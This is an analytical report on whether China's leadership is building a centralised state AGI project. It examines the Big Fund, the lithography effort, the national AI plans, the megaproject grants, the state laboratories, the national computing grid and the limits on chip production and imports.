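In July 2022, following the second round, the Party's disciplinary body began investigating the fund's former president, Ding Wenwu, two weeks after a similar probe into its former chief executive, Lu Jun, the South China Morning Post reported. In the wider crackdown on the chip industry, a court convicted Zhao Weiguo, former chairman of the chipmaking conglomerate Tsinghua Unigroup, of corruption and embezzlement and gave him a suspended death sentence, Caixin (2025) reported. The cases made officials cautious about paying out money from the third round, which slowed the fund down.

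Local governments also backed chip ventures that failed. The best known is Wuhan Hongxin, a venture outside the Big Fund that promised a plant worth 128 billion yuan. It dismissed its staff in 2021 without bringing a chip to market.

China has made gains too. The fund invested early in SMIC, which made a 7-nanometre phone chip for Huawei in 2023 even though export controls had blocked equipment that many considered necessary. Caixin's *China's 'Big Fund' Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026) reported that by February 2026 the fund was selling some of its early holdings. Chinese companies have also become strong in etching, the step that carves the printed pattern into the wafer. One of them, AMEC, had more than 5,000 etching chambers installed by the end of 2024.

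The value of China's chip exports rose 103.9 percent in the first eight months of 2026, to $256.75 billion, according to Global Times' *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. The average price per unit rose 95.8 percent over the same period, so the number of chips exported grew by only about 4 percent.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement the fund caused. American Affairs gives much of the credit to American export controls. Before October 2022 Chinese chipmakers were reluctant to rely on inferior domestic tools. Once they lost access to many foreign tools, they turned to Chinese toolmakers, who gained experience on real production lines that subsidies had not provided. By late 2025 officials were also typically rejecting plans for new plants in which domestic tools made up less than half the equipment.

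### What would carry over to AI

The lithography project has had two advantages that the Big Fund lacked. Its engineers, like the bomb designers, are copying something that already exists, and no foreign company will sell it to them. The fund had to pick winners across dozens of markets, often while better foreign products were still on sale. For this narrower task, China's leaders have been able to organise a secret national project around a private company. A Beijing project might not need a new ministry either, and outsiders might see only a familiar company with unusual powers.

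But AI developers have businesses to lose, whereas no Chinese company had a profitable EUV business to give up when Huawei took charge. The resentment of Huawei suggests that AI developers might also resent a coordinator, especially a rival. A complete cut-off of foreign chips would make their situation more like that of the lithography companies, because developers who could no longer obtain computing power for themselves would have less to lose by joining.

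### The five tests

| Test | EUV project | Big Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Decision by the top leadership | Very likely, though no order is public | Partly: it began with a State Council plan in 2014 |
| One chain of command | Largely, from Ding through Huawei | No: the fund had considerable autonomy, and ministries pursued their own agendas |
| Pooled resources | Yes for people and expertise; the budget is unknown | Money only, spread widely |
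| Goal at the frontier of general AI | No | No |
| Rivals absorbed or subordinated | Partly, among lithography companies | No |

The last row needs the most qualification. Aishengna absorbed teams from two other companies, which resembles a merger by the state, but this concerned DUV. At least three ways of producing EUV light are still competing, and not all the teams depend on Beijing for funding. In November 2026 the start-up EUVIC Optics raised about 50 million yuan for its own light source, with a Singaporean fund as the main investor, iXBT reported. Neither programme has merged any of the companies that build China's leading AI models.

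## The national AI plans, the state laboratories and the question of intent

The government's AI plans, research grants and laboratories come closer to pursuing general AI than the bomb programme or the lithography project, which had other goals. Most of them are public, and they are the best available evidence of what China's leaders want from AI, although careful readers of the same documents have reached opposite conclusions.

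### What the leadership has said

The first national AI plan grew out of a speech Xi Jinping gave to China's academies of science and engineering in June 2014. He described a report which predicted that robots with AI would transform the world economy, and he wondered whether Chinese manufacturers could compete. Pan Yunhe, an AI researcher and vice-president of the engineering academy, then formed a team to work out a long-term strategy, according to the Greek news site Enikos, which was summarising a New York Times article. Parts of the plan are almost identical to a paper by Pan.

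The State Council published the plan in July 2017, with the goals of closing the gap with the leading countries by 2020, leading in some priority technologies by 2025 and becoming the world leader by 2030. Development Solutions' *China's '1+N' funding strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a study for the European Commission, reports that 15 government and military bodies shared the office that coordinated the work. The plan included general AI as a research topic, in a phrase that the Jamestown Foundation translates as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory".

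China's top leaders first used the term 通用人工智能 in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The Politburo stressed the development of 通用人工智能 and of an "innovation ecosystem" around it. A couple of months later, a commentary in the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, explained that the term meant systems able to do several kinds of task, and that they were at an early stage. The industry ministry then included 通用人工智能 in a funding round alongside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. The projects it described were to build data centres with 1,024 graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, by 2025. American companies were building clusters of 100,000 at the time.

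In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through science, industry, public services and government. The plan's numerical targets are for how widely AI is used. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, the plan calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach a usage rate of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The government has not explained how it will measure the usage rate.

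The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature passed in March 2026, gave AI far more prominence than its predecessor did. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who contributed to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. One passage encourages work on AI agents, robots and other fields, and calls for researchers to "explore pathways toward the development of" 通用人工智能. That term does not appear in the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) notes that the planners also promised "extraordinary measures" to support AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields.

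Xi spoke about AI several times in 2026. On 20 January he called it an "epoch-making" transformation (Tom's Hardware, *Xi Jinping calls AI 'epoch-making' as China's focus tightens on domestic tech*, 2026). In February, at a technology park outside Beijing, he told an AI-industry audience of entrepreneurs, researchers and officials that China must make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings, the same "magic weapon" he had praised in 2014.

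The February remark is the closest Xi came in 2026 to the language of a Beijing project. But he has made similar remarks about many technologies for more than a decade, and he did not name an undertaking, a budget or a person in charge. In a longer speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, he supported open-source AI and said that AI must always remain under human control. He would have little reason to encourage companies to release their models openly if he were about to gather the country's best ones into a secret state project.

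### The megaproject

China calls its largest research programmes "megaprojects". Earlier ones produced the C919 airliner and a robotic lunar lander, so a megaproject for AI seems like the kind of effort that would qualify as a Beijing project. The Ministry of Science and Technology opened an AI megaproject for applications in October 2018 and planned to run it until 2030. It was the "1" in the "1+N" funding scheme, in which "N" stood for AI topics that officials would add to existing research programmes.

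In practice the megaproject is a grant competition. For each round, China's Ministry of Science and Technology publishes a list of research tasks and invites bids. In 2021, applicants first submitted an outline of about 3,000 Chinese characters and then a full proposal, according to the ministry's *科技部关于发布科技创新2030—"新一代人工智能"重大项目2021年度项目申报指南的通知* (2021). The ministry told them to bring together the best teams in the country and "concentrate strength", but its own rules made that difficult. For most tasks in the 2020 round, it planned to support only one or two projects, each with at most ten institutions and a term of three to five years, according to its *科技创新2030—"新一代人工智能"重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*.

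The teams also had to raise money elsewhere. In 2020, those working on chips and sensors had to add at least one yuan to each yuan from the central government, and those working on applications had to add two. In the 2021 edition of the guide, the ministry asked for four yuan for each yuan of central funding on two farming tasks, including a system for diagnosing livestock diseases. In the 2022 edition, it set aside 40 million yuan for up to eight projects by young scientists, with a limit of 5 million each.

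| Round | Research tasks | Planned central funding (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 16 | 870 |
| 2020 | 22 | 560 |
| 2021 | 21 | 534 |
| 2022 | 16 | 472 |

These budgets add up to 2.44 billion yuan, roughly $350 million. ChinaTalk gives a total of $300 million, which may be lower because the ministry awarded less than it planned. In May 2020 a ministry official put the first two batches of projects at 1 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China invests big in developing new generation AI-techs* (2020). If those were the 2018 and 2020 rounds, the ministry spent much less than the 1.43 billion yuan it had planned, and the total for all four rounds falls to about $300 million. Either way, the central government planned to spend less on the megaproject over several years than a project at the Manhattan rate would spend in two days.

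The 2018 round was to support up to 39 projects, which works out at about 22 million yuan ($3.3 million) each. The whole round was worth about $130 million, which would probably have paid for one of the world's larger AI clusters at the time, so lack of money does not fully explain why the ministry split the funding among so many projects.

A better explanation is that few people in 2018 thought a single large cluster was the way to make progress. OpenAI's GPT-3, which persuaded many researchers that simply making language models bigger would work, came out two years later. The Chinese planners had divided AI into five directions, including "swarm intelligence", in which many simple agents cooperate, and systems that combine human and machine judgement. Spreading grants across all five was a reasonable hedge, and it suited the institutions that applied. *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government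 Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu et al., 2020) found that universities or government institutes led all but two of the projects in the first round. These institutions were used to running research grants, but few had done engineering at the scale of a large training run.

The ministry has kept this design even though language models have since shown what concentrated computing can do. It opened another round in November 2025, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025), and one more in June 2026. Under the latest conditions, listed in NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"* (2026), a project can still involve no more than ten institutions, and its leader only has to work on it for six months a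 year. Foreign scientists employed in mainland China may lead projects. The bomb programme, by contrast, had closed sites and compulsory transfers.

There may be other grants that outsiders cannot see. The Chinese title of the 2026 call refers to "public projects" (公开项目), which allows for others awarded without open competition. Three of the 16 original megaprojects were military, and the government published nothing about them. But a secret part of the AI megaproject would still need chips and experienced staff, and the companies that have most of both have kept releasing models.

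### The larger sums

Much more state money has reached AI through investment funds than through research grants. Economists cited by Enikos estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages less than $8 billion a year, about a tenth of the Manhattan Project's rate. Colvin and colleagues' estimate for 2018, an upper limit of $6 billion, is similar in scale.

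Later announcements were larger. In 2025 the government and state banks pledged hundreds of billions of dollars more. The Bank of China pledged 1 trillion yuan over five years for AI models, robotics, new materials, biomanufacturing and drones. The national AI fund, which drew part of its capital from the third round of the Big Fund, invests in early-stage projects, according to *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (Cao, 2025). A fund that buys small stakes in young companies makes them more independent of the established developers, so its effect is nearly the opposite of a merger's.

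Official totals also tend to overstate how much AI research the state supports. When Colvin and colleagues searched the ministry's other main research programmes for AI-related keywords, they found 61 projects, but only 11 were primarily about AI under the definition the American government uses for its own spending. In all, they identified $138 million of Chinese government spending on AI research in 2018 that was at least partly comparable with American figures. They called this a lower bound and thought a reliable national total impossible, because about 90 percent of the Chinese government's civilian research spending went through channels they could not examine.

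### The state-backed laboratories

Five state-backed efforts come up most often in discussions of a Chinese AGI project. Reliable budget figures for them are scarce, so their models and staff are a better guide to what they can do.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) opened in 2018 with support from the science ministry and the city of Beijing. Its first chairman was Zhang Hongjiang, a former Microsoft researcher. For a short time it was arguably the most ambitious AI laboratory in China. In June 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), ten times as many as GPT-3. That comparison overstates the difference between the two models, because Wu Dao used only some of its parameters for any one input. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University professor who led the work, also founded Zhipu (now Z.ai), which became one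 of China's strongest private developers while BAAI fell behind. Qian reports in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that BAAI now expects the main route to AGI to be "world models", which predict how an environment will respond to an action.

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) openly pursues AGI. Zhu Songchun, formerly of the University of California, Los Angeles, founded it in 2020 with backing from the city and the science and education ministries. According to CSET, he recruited some 30 leading scientists from American and British universities. The institute has deliberately avoided very large language models. It follows a "small data, big task" approach, drawing on brain science to try to build agents that learn a wide range of abilities from few examples, as a child does. In 2024 it presented Tong Tong, a simulated girl who sets herself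 small chores in a virtual home. This is serious research, but Tong Tong does not compete with the models that programmers and companies pay to use.

Peng Cheng Laboratory, in Shenzhen, also dates from 2018. Its director, the computer scientist Gao Wen, has briefed Xi on AI. In 2021 the laboratory and Huawei released PanGu-α, a Chinese language model with up to 200 billion parameters that they had trained on Huawei's own chips. The project was an important early test of whether China could train large models without American hardware. Shanghai AI Laboratory opened in 2020 under Tang Xiao'ou, the founder of the facial-recognition company SenseTime, and Zhou Bowen runs it now. It has released InternLM, a series of capable open models. Zhou wants to combine general and specialist models, and he sees interaction with the physical world as the last stage on the way to AGI.

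In Wuhan, the city government, Huawei and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences have a joint programme that places AI in factories, shops and public administration and uses the data collected there to improve the systems. The programme is closer to the "AI+" plan than to a laboratory trying to train the world's best model, although some of its researchers hope it will also lead to AGI.

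Each of these laboratories has a different theory of general intelligence, and none directs another. Several work on robots and simulated environments, which Qian attributes partly to conviction and partly to a shortage of computing power. If physical experience matters more than the number of chips, China's factories become an advantage. This variety would suit a government that wanted a wide portfolio of research. But a single project would have to choose between the theories and reject those of some of the country's most senior AI scientists.

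### Why none of them leads

Money is part of the reason. In early 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than 150 times the planned central funding for the first four rounds of the megaproject. Companies also have customers, who help fund new models and report problems with existing ones.

The laboratories have also had trouble keeping their advantage in talent. Tang's career shows how a state laboratory can train a team that does its best-known work elsewhere. This may suit the government. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, points out in DigiChina's forum that state universities and institutes produce a much larger share of research breakthroughs in China than in the United States. He adds that Chinese policymakers have long worried about how few of these breakthroughs reach the market. The new Five-Year Plan therefore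 gives leading companies "greater autonomy" to choose technical routes and partners in state-funded projects, which is strong evidence that the government isn't preparing to take over those decisions.

The laboratories' directors have had more success influencing policy. In April 2025 the Politburo invited Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, to brief its study session on AI. Qian explains that Zheng thinks AGI must cope with physical surroundings and human society as well as process data. Qian also finds that the passage on AI in the Five-Year Plan closely follows ideas that Zhou and other scientists had already put forward. The plan's line about exploring pathways to AGI also resembles a phrase in the city of Beijing's AI measures of May 2023, "exploring new paths toward AGI". The national planners seem to have taken the wording from scientists and a city government.

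State laboratories could still surprise outsiders. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that feeds records of its own use of tools back into training, and reported that it had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The institute presented the work as a contribution to the "AI+" plan, though American developers would call it a step towards AI that improves itself.

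### Do China's leaders want AGI?

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation argued in October 2025 that AGI was already a top-priority project in China's increasingly centralised planning system, and that it had moved from an implicit aim in 2017 to an explicit one. CSET's researchers are more cautious about attributing that aim to the central government, but they take BIGAI's ambitions seriously as part of a wider Chinese effort and urge foreign governments to watch it.

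In early 2025, ChinaTalk published an imagined debate on the question between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic", and judged that the Skeptic had the better case. It found "no moonshot AGI project, no centralized push". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke similarly wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and that there was no sign of an investment like the Manhattan Project.

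Some of the disagreement arises because 通用人工智能 can mean either "general-purpose AI" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Two writers drew opposite conclusions from the same line of the Five-Year Plan. Johanna Costigan, an editor of the DigiChina forum, translates the goal as "general-purpose AI" and considers it weaker than what American developers mean by AGI. Qian notes that the plan's next sentence refers separately to "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型). If the planners already had a term for models like ChatGPT, they probably meant something more ambitious by 通用人工智能. Qian's reading is more convincing for 2026, but the term's meaning may have changed since 2023, so the People's Daily commentary from that year was not necessarily deceptive.

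But the planners called for "decisive breakthroughs" in core technologies such as chips, and only for efforts to "explore" AGI. If officials had decided to build AGI, they would probably have set a date or a target for it, as they did for the spread of AI agents.

Qian's distinction also weakens part of Johnson's case. Johnson treats an industry ministry meeting in June 2025 as evidence that AGI had entered national industrial strategy, but the phrase he quotes from it is 通用大模型, the term for general-purpose models. None of the phrases he quotes from the "AI+" plan contains the Chinese term for AGI. He acknowledges that Xi didn't use it either when urging scientists in 2018 to enter the "uncharted zones" of AI. Although the 2017 plan included research on general AI, none of the 16 tasks in the megaproject's first round had general AI in its title. The local evidence is more explicit but shows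 less ambition, such as the "general AI" competitions in Anhui and Inner Mongolia in which companies entered applications.

Johnson is more convincing when he says that wide deployment and frontier research support each other. American developers also sell AI to factories and hospitals, and use the income to train better models. A Chinese leader could sensibly want both, so China's emphasis on factories and hospitals doesn't rule out an interest in AGI, though sceptics often cite it as if it did.

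The sceptics' best evidence is how the state has used its resources. China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, according to one estimate cited by ChinaTalk. That was enough for several clusters of 100,000, but the chips went to many smaller and often underused data centres. The government also made Baidu wait months for permission to release its first chatbot to the public in 2023. Leaders who believed they were in an urgent race to AGI would probably have concentrated the chips and approved the chatbot sooner.

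Other parts of the sceptical case are out of date. The megaproject's main grants and the 1,024-processor data centres reflect decisions made in 2023 or earlier. ChinaTalk also cited investors' small investments in Chinese start-ups as a sign that the country was not seriously competing. Ding Xuexiang's promise that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition" was a diplomatic statement that would have been useful to him whatever the leadership intended.

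It is also hard to separate what the leaders want from what they can do with the chips available to them. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products, and attributes this partly to American limits on chips. If those limits loosened or Chinese chips improved enough, the leaders' preference for applications might prove weaker than it looks.

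### How the models of 2026 changed the argument

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) was premature in declaring the American lead gone, since it had clearly reopened by November. But Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 made it hard to argue that Chinese developers were content to follow. An article in The Wire China called this view a misconception, and blamed it on analysts who had inferred from Beijing's emphasis on deployment that China was "not AGI-pilled", meaning that it did not believe in AGI.

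The new models showed that Chinese companies were aiming for the frontier. They are weaker evidence of the government's intentions, because private companies built them under the existing system. If anything, they gave the leadership less reason to merge those companies, since competition was producing the kind of model that a state project would have been meant to build.

China's leaders might still act if a model frightened them. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a discussion held days after Xi's speech in Shanghai, members of the newsletter's staff interpreted his remarks as treating AI as a normal technology that, like the internet, should be cheap and widely available. They thought his view could change quickly once a Chinese company built a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. In one scenario, the government would keep such a model for its own use, partly nationalise the company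 and let it release only a weakened version. Three of the participants gave this scenario a 15 percent chance. Even then, the state would control only that developer, and the others would still be competing.

Official statements in the autumn were still about adoption. In September, *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described Chinese officials as intent on AI that they could spread through the economy and monitor at every level. In November, NDRC officials said they would expand the "AI+" plan across industries until 2030 (China Daily, *Use of AI to expand across industries*, 2026). On this evidence, China's leaders are what Qian calls "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled": they think AGI is worth researching and want Chinese companies near the frontier, but have not decided to build AGI themselves.

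### The five tests

The plans pass the test of a decision by the top leadership only in a weak sense. Xi and the Party's central bodies have made AI a national priority, but nobody has shown that they have decided to build AGI.

China's AI plans and state laboratories have no single chain of command. The office behind the 2017 plan had 15 members, a council of 31 agencies oversaw the "1+N" funding, and the laboratories depend on different cities and ministries. There is no public sign that the Central Science and Technology Commission has tried to direct them all towards AGI.

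The megaproject fails the test of pooled resources most clearly, because its rules divide each round of funding among dozens of teams. The state investment funds have far more money but also spread it widely.

The record is strongest on the goal of reaching the frontier of general AI. BIGAI was founded to pursue AGI, BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory have their own theories of how to reach it, and since March 2026 the Five-Year Plan has encouraged researchers to explore it. This goes beyond anything in the bomb programme or the chip projects, though the laboratories that take the goal most literally do not have the best models.

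The state has not absorbed rival developers or taken control of them through any of these programmes. The most notable movement of talent was in the other direction, from BAAI's Wu Dao team to private companies.

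## The national computing network and the limits on chips

The Chinese state plans to spend far more on computing than it has ever spent on AI research grants. If the leadership wanted to start a Beijing project quickly, the national computing network would be the obvious source of chips. But its designers meant it to serve thousands of users at once, and China has too few good chips to fill it.

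### From "East Data, West Computing" to a single grid

The NDRC launched the national computing network in 2022 under a programme called "East Data, West Computing" (东数西算). The programme's target for 2025 was a national capacity of 300 exaflops, according to Hanso's *More Than Meets the AI* (2025). One exaflops is a billion billion calculations per second.

Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, has taken on 75 exaflops of work from Beijing, including model training for ByteDance, DeepSeek and Baidu, according to Global Times' *China establishes National Data Group in Xiong'an*. A direct optical cable carries data between the two cities in 2.1 milliseconds. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reported that electricity in the region costs about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour and that the climate is cold enough to cool the machines naturally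 for nearly ten months a year.

China has built national networks of this kind before. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025) describes how the government sent electricity from west to east by making state companies pay for the lines and compelling eastern provinces to take the power. One 1,287-mile line took less than three years to build, while a shorter American line took more than 15 years to get from proposal to groundbreaking. Beijing can therefore probably build and connect the data centres. The harder problem is that computing, unlike electricity, is not interchangeable between sources.

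In April 2026 China's leadership made computing one of its "Six Networks", alongside water, power, telecommunications, underground pipelines and logistics. On 9 June Bloomberg reported that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026).

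Under the plan, at least 80 percent of the technology would come from Chinese suppliers, and the scattered data centres would form a single network by 2028. Most of the money would come from very long-term government bonds and state investment funds, according to The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*. Upgrades to the power supply could raise the total cost to 5 trillion yuan or more. The plan was still at an early stage, and Bloomberg's sources warned that the details could change, according to The Insider's *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров*.

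*China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), by the research firm Trivium China, points out that the NDRC and two other agencies had issued guidelines for the network in January 2025, and that officials had projected the same 2 trillion yuan at the launch. The 2028 date is also close to the old schedule, under which the state would link facilities in 2027 and 2028 and have the main framework in place by 2029. So the June report is poor evidence that China's leaders had suddenly decided to race.

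### How the budget compares

Trivium also called the sum "peanuts" compared with the $760 billion that the largest American cloud companies were set to invest in 2026. Seven weeks later, on 31 July, the official figure doubled when NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi said that computing networks would receive 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). Jiang expected companies to provide most of it. The June figure had left out private spending by companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which probably explains much of the difference.

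| | Per year | Share of the Manhattan rate | Share of US cloud companies' 2026 investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project at the Manhattan rate (0.4% of GDP) | 560 billion yuan ($82 billion) | 100% | 11% |
| Plan reported in June | 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) | 71% | 8% |
| NDRC projection of July | 800 billion yuan ($118 billion) | 143% | 16% |

The network's budget therefore resembles the Manhattan Project's only in size. It would pay for buildings, cables and chips that hospitals, city governments and thousands of companies would share. In the larger version, private companies would decide how to spend much of the money.

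Trivium's comparison with American spending is fair, but the supply of chips may be a tighter limit than money. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) values Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at $6.4 billion and rates it at 81,000 "H100-equivalents". This unit (H100e) compares a chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. It doesn't account for memory, networking or software. At Horinger's cost, 400 billion yuan would buy about 750,000 H100e a year, while Huawei's whole output in 2026 will be about 880,000. Epoch seems to assume that a megawatt costs the same in China as in the United States, so it may overstate Chinese costs. If it does, the same money would pay for more chips, and the shortage would limit the project even sooner.

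### The National Data Group

In October 2026 the central government founded China National Data Group, the hundredth company it administers directly. The group's job is to develop data resources, which companies can use to train models, and to remove barriers to sharing them across regions and industries. State telecom and power companies back it, according to The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*. The National Data Administration, a government agency founded in 2023, still makes data policy.

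Ding Xuexiang, who heads the Central Science and Technology Commission and oversees the secret lithography project, spoke at the inauguration. He called the company's creation a "major strategic decision" by the Party leadership under Xi, as Key4biz's *Cina, nasce il National Data Group* reported. He also told government departments, local authorities and other companies to support it.

A Beijing project would need data as well as chips, and a central company with Ding's support could collect it. So far, though, the group's task is to supply data to a national market. Its founding also shows how the leadership creates a new national organisation. It sets up a company, gives it a headquarters and sends a vice premier to open it. There has been no such ceremony for an AGI project, although a secret project would not have one.

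### Sharing chips is easier than combining them

To pool the country's computing, the government is expanding a national platform that connects local platforms in 31 provincial-level regions. The platform is a marketplace with more than 10,000 business users, 200 service providers and 2,000 computing products. A company in Shanghai can use it to find spare machines in Inner Mongolia. Each job runs in one place, so it matters little whether other jobs run on different types of chip a thousand kilometres away.

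Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips working together on a single job. Each chip works on part of the data or part of the model, and the chips must keep exchanging results. Epoch AI explains that communication takes up more time as a cluster grows, leaving chips idle while they wait for data. Each chip in one of Nvidia's current 72-chip racks can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others in the rack, but the speed falls to 100 gigabytes a second between racks.

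Training a model across cities is harder still. Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion parameters, and each has its own copy. After every step, the sites must exchange corrections to those parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each site has to send 2 terabytes, which would take 20 seconds on a connection that carries 100 gigabytes a second. The calculation itself might take no longer than that. The 2.1-millisecond delay between Ulanqab and Beijing would hardly matter compared with the time needed to send the data. Engineers can have the sites exchange corrections less often, but the two copies then diverge and each calculation improves the model less.

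Mixing chips causes a different loss. If half the chips in a cluster are twice as fast as the others and all of them get the same amount of work, the fast ones spend half their time waiting, and the cluster loses a third of its total speed. Engineers can reduce this loss by giving the slow chips less work, but that is difficult when the chips also differ in memory and run on different software, as Nvidia's and Huawei's do.

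China's stock of chips is unusually mixed. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk in April 2026, counts four kinds of Nvidia chip that China bought legally, several more that smugglers brought in, two generations of Huawei's Ascend chips and the products of at least nine other Chinese companies. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has written software, FlagOS, that supports 35 chips from 21 makers. Global Times reported that developers can adapt a new model to 12 of those chips within a day. FlagOS makes it much easier to run the same model on different chips, but it is still far from allowing developers to train one model on a mix of them.

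Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* is more optimistic about distance, reporting that a Chinese test network linking 40 cities reaches 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl sells data-centre services, and the figure comes from the network's operators. Even if the figure is accurate for the jobs they tested, it does not show that a frontier model could train at that efficiency on a mixture of Chinese and American chips.

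Many of the data centres also stand partly empty. Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of the chipmaker SMIC, has compared the rush to build them with building highways before there is any traffic, according to Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*. Trivium China (2026) noted that Inner Mongolia plans to expand its computing more than tenfold, although the central government has repeatedly told local officials not to overbuild. Idle chips are the easiest for a state to take, but they are likely to be in small or badly equipped centres that are hard to use for training.

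### How many chips China can make

Huawei is the largest Chinese maker of AI chips. Epoch expects it to produce about 1.5 million in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million, each several times as powerful as a Huawei chip, so Huawei's output measured in H100 equivalents is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch's highest estimate is 6 percent.

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many calculations per second as an H100. Chinese engineers who spoke to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues for *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* put Huawei's chips roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones. Huawei tries to make up for this by connecting more chips together, and its Atlas 950 system will link up to 8,192. The most distant chips in such a system communicate through several shared connections, any of which can become congested. Huawei has not published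 measurements showing how much congestion slows the system.

Memory is the main limit on Huawei's output in 2026. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects them to use up the stockpile in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips will contain Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, which suits one stage of running a finished model but is a poor choice for training.

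Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, but if Huawei had to rely on them alone, it would produce only about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. In Epoch's optimistic case, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's processors, also has little spare capacity. Tom's Hardware reported that SMIC's most advanced stable production process was running at more than 93 percent of capacity.

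### Models trained on Chinese chips

Chinese developers can now train large models without American hardware. In June 2026 the delivery company Meituan announced that it had trained LongCat-2.0 on a cluster of 50,000 domestic accelerators. In early December China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview, a model with 285 billion parameters, after training it from start to finish on 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The company livestreamed three days of the training.

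These runs are an advance. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, the run failed even though Huawei sent engineers to help, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips.

They are also small by American standards. By ChinaTalk's figures, a 910C is worth about 0.77 of an H100, so China Telecom used the equivalent of roughly 6,300 H100s. If Meituan's chips were as good, its cluster was equivalent to about 38,000. The largest American data centre already had 100,000 in September 2024. Some analysts also questioned Meituan's announcement, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examined whether it was technically plausible.

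China Telecom, a state operator that would run a large part of the national computing grid, now has both data centres and a team that can train a model on Chinese chips. The government could start a project there if it didn't want to take over a private company, although China Telecom's model can't compete with Kimi or DeepSeek.

Private developers openly complain about the shortage. When the Shanghai company MiniMax released its M4 model, its founder, Yan Junjie, gave the model 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power.

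### Foreign chips and the American controls

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips but calculated about as fast as the chips they replaced. The US government banned both a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, with about 15 percent of the calculating power of its best chip at the time, and Chinese companies bought almost 1.5 million before sales stopped in April 2025. The H20 is weak for training, but its high memory bandwidth makes it very good at running trained models.

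The US government later approved sales of the more powerful H200 to about ten Chinese companies, but no chips had arrived by June 2026. These sales could change the balance more than anything Huawei does. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Smugglers have brought large numbers of banned chips into China. ChinaTalk's central estimate is 452,000 H100e, with a range from under 200,000 to more than 1.3 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose 30 percent when prosecutors revealed a single case, in which executives of the server maker Supermicro allegedly planned to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China.

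Beijing has also been restricting foreign chips. Since August 2025 it has required data centres to obtain at least half of their chips from Chinese suppliers, and by that November it had banned foreign AI chips from state-funded projects. It reportedly told builders to remove them from projects less than 30 percent complete. The national grid would therefore contain mostly weaker chips, while the best ones would stay with private companies.

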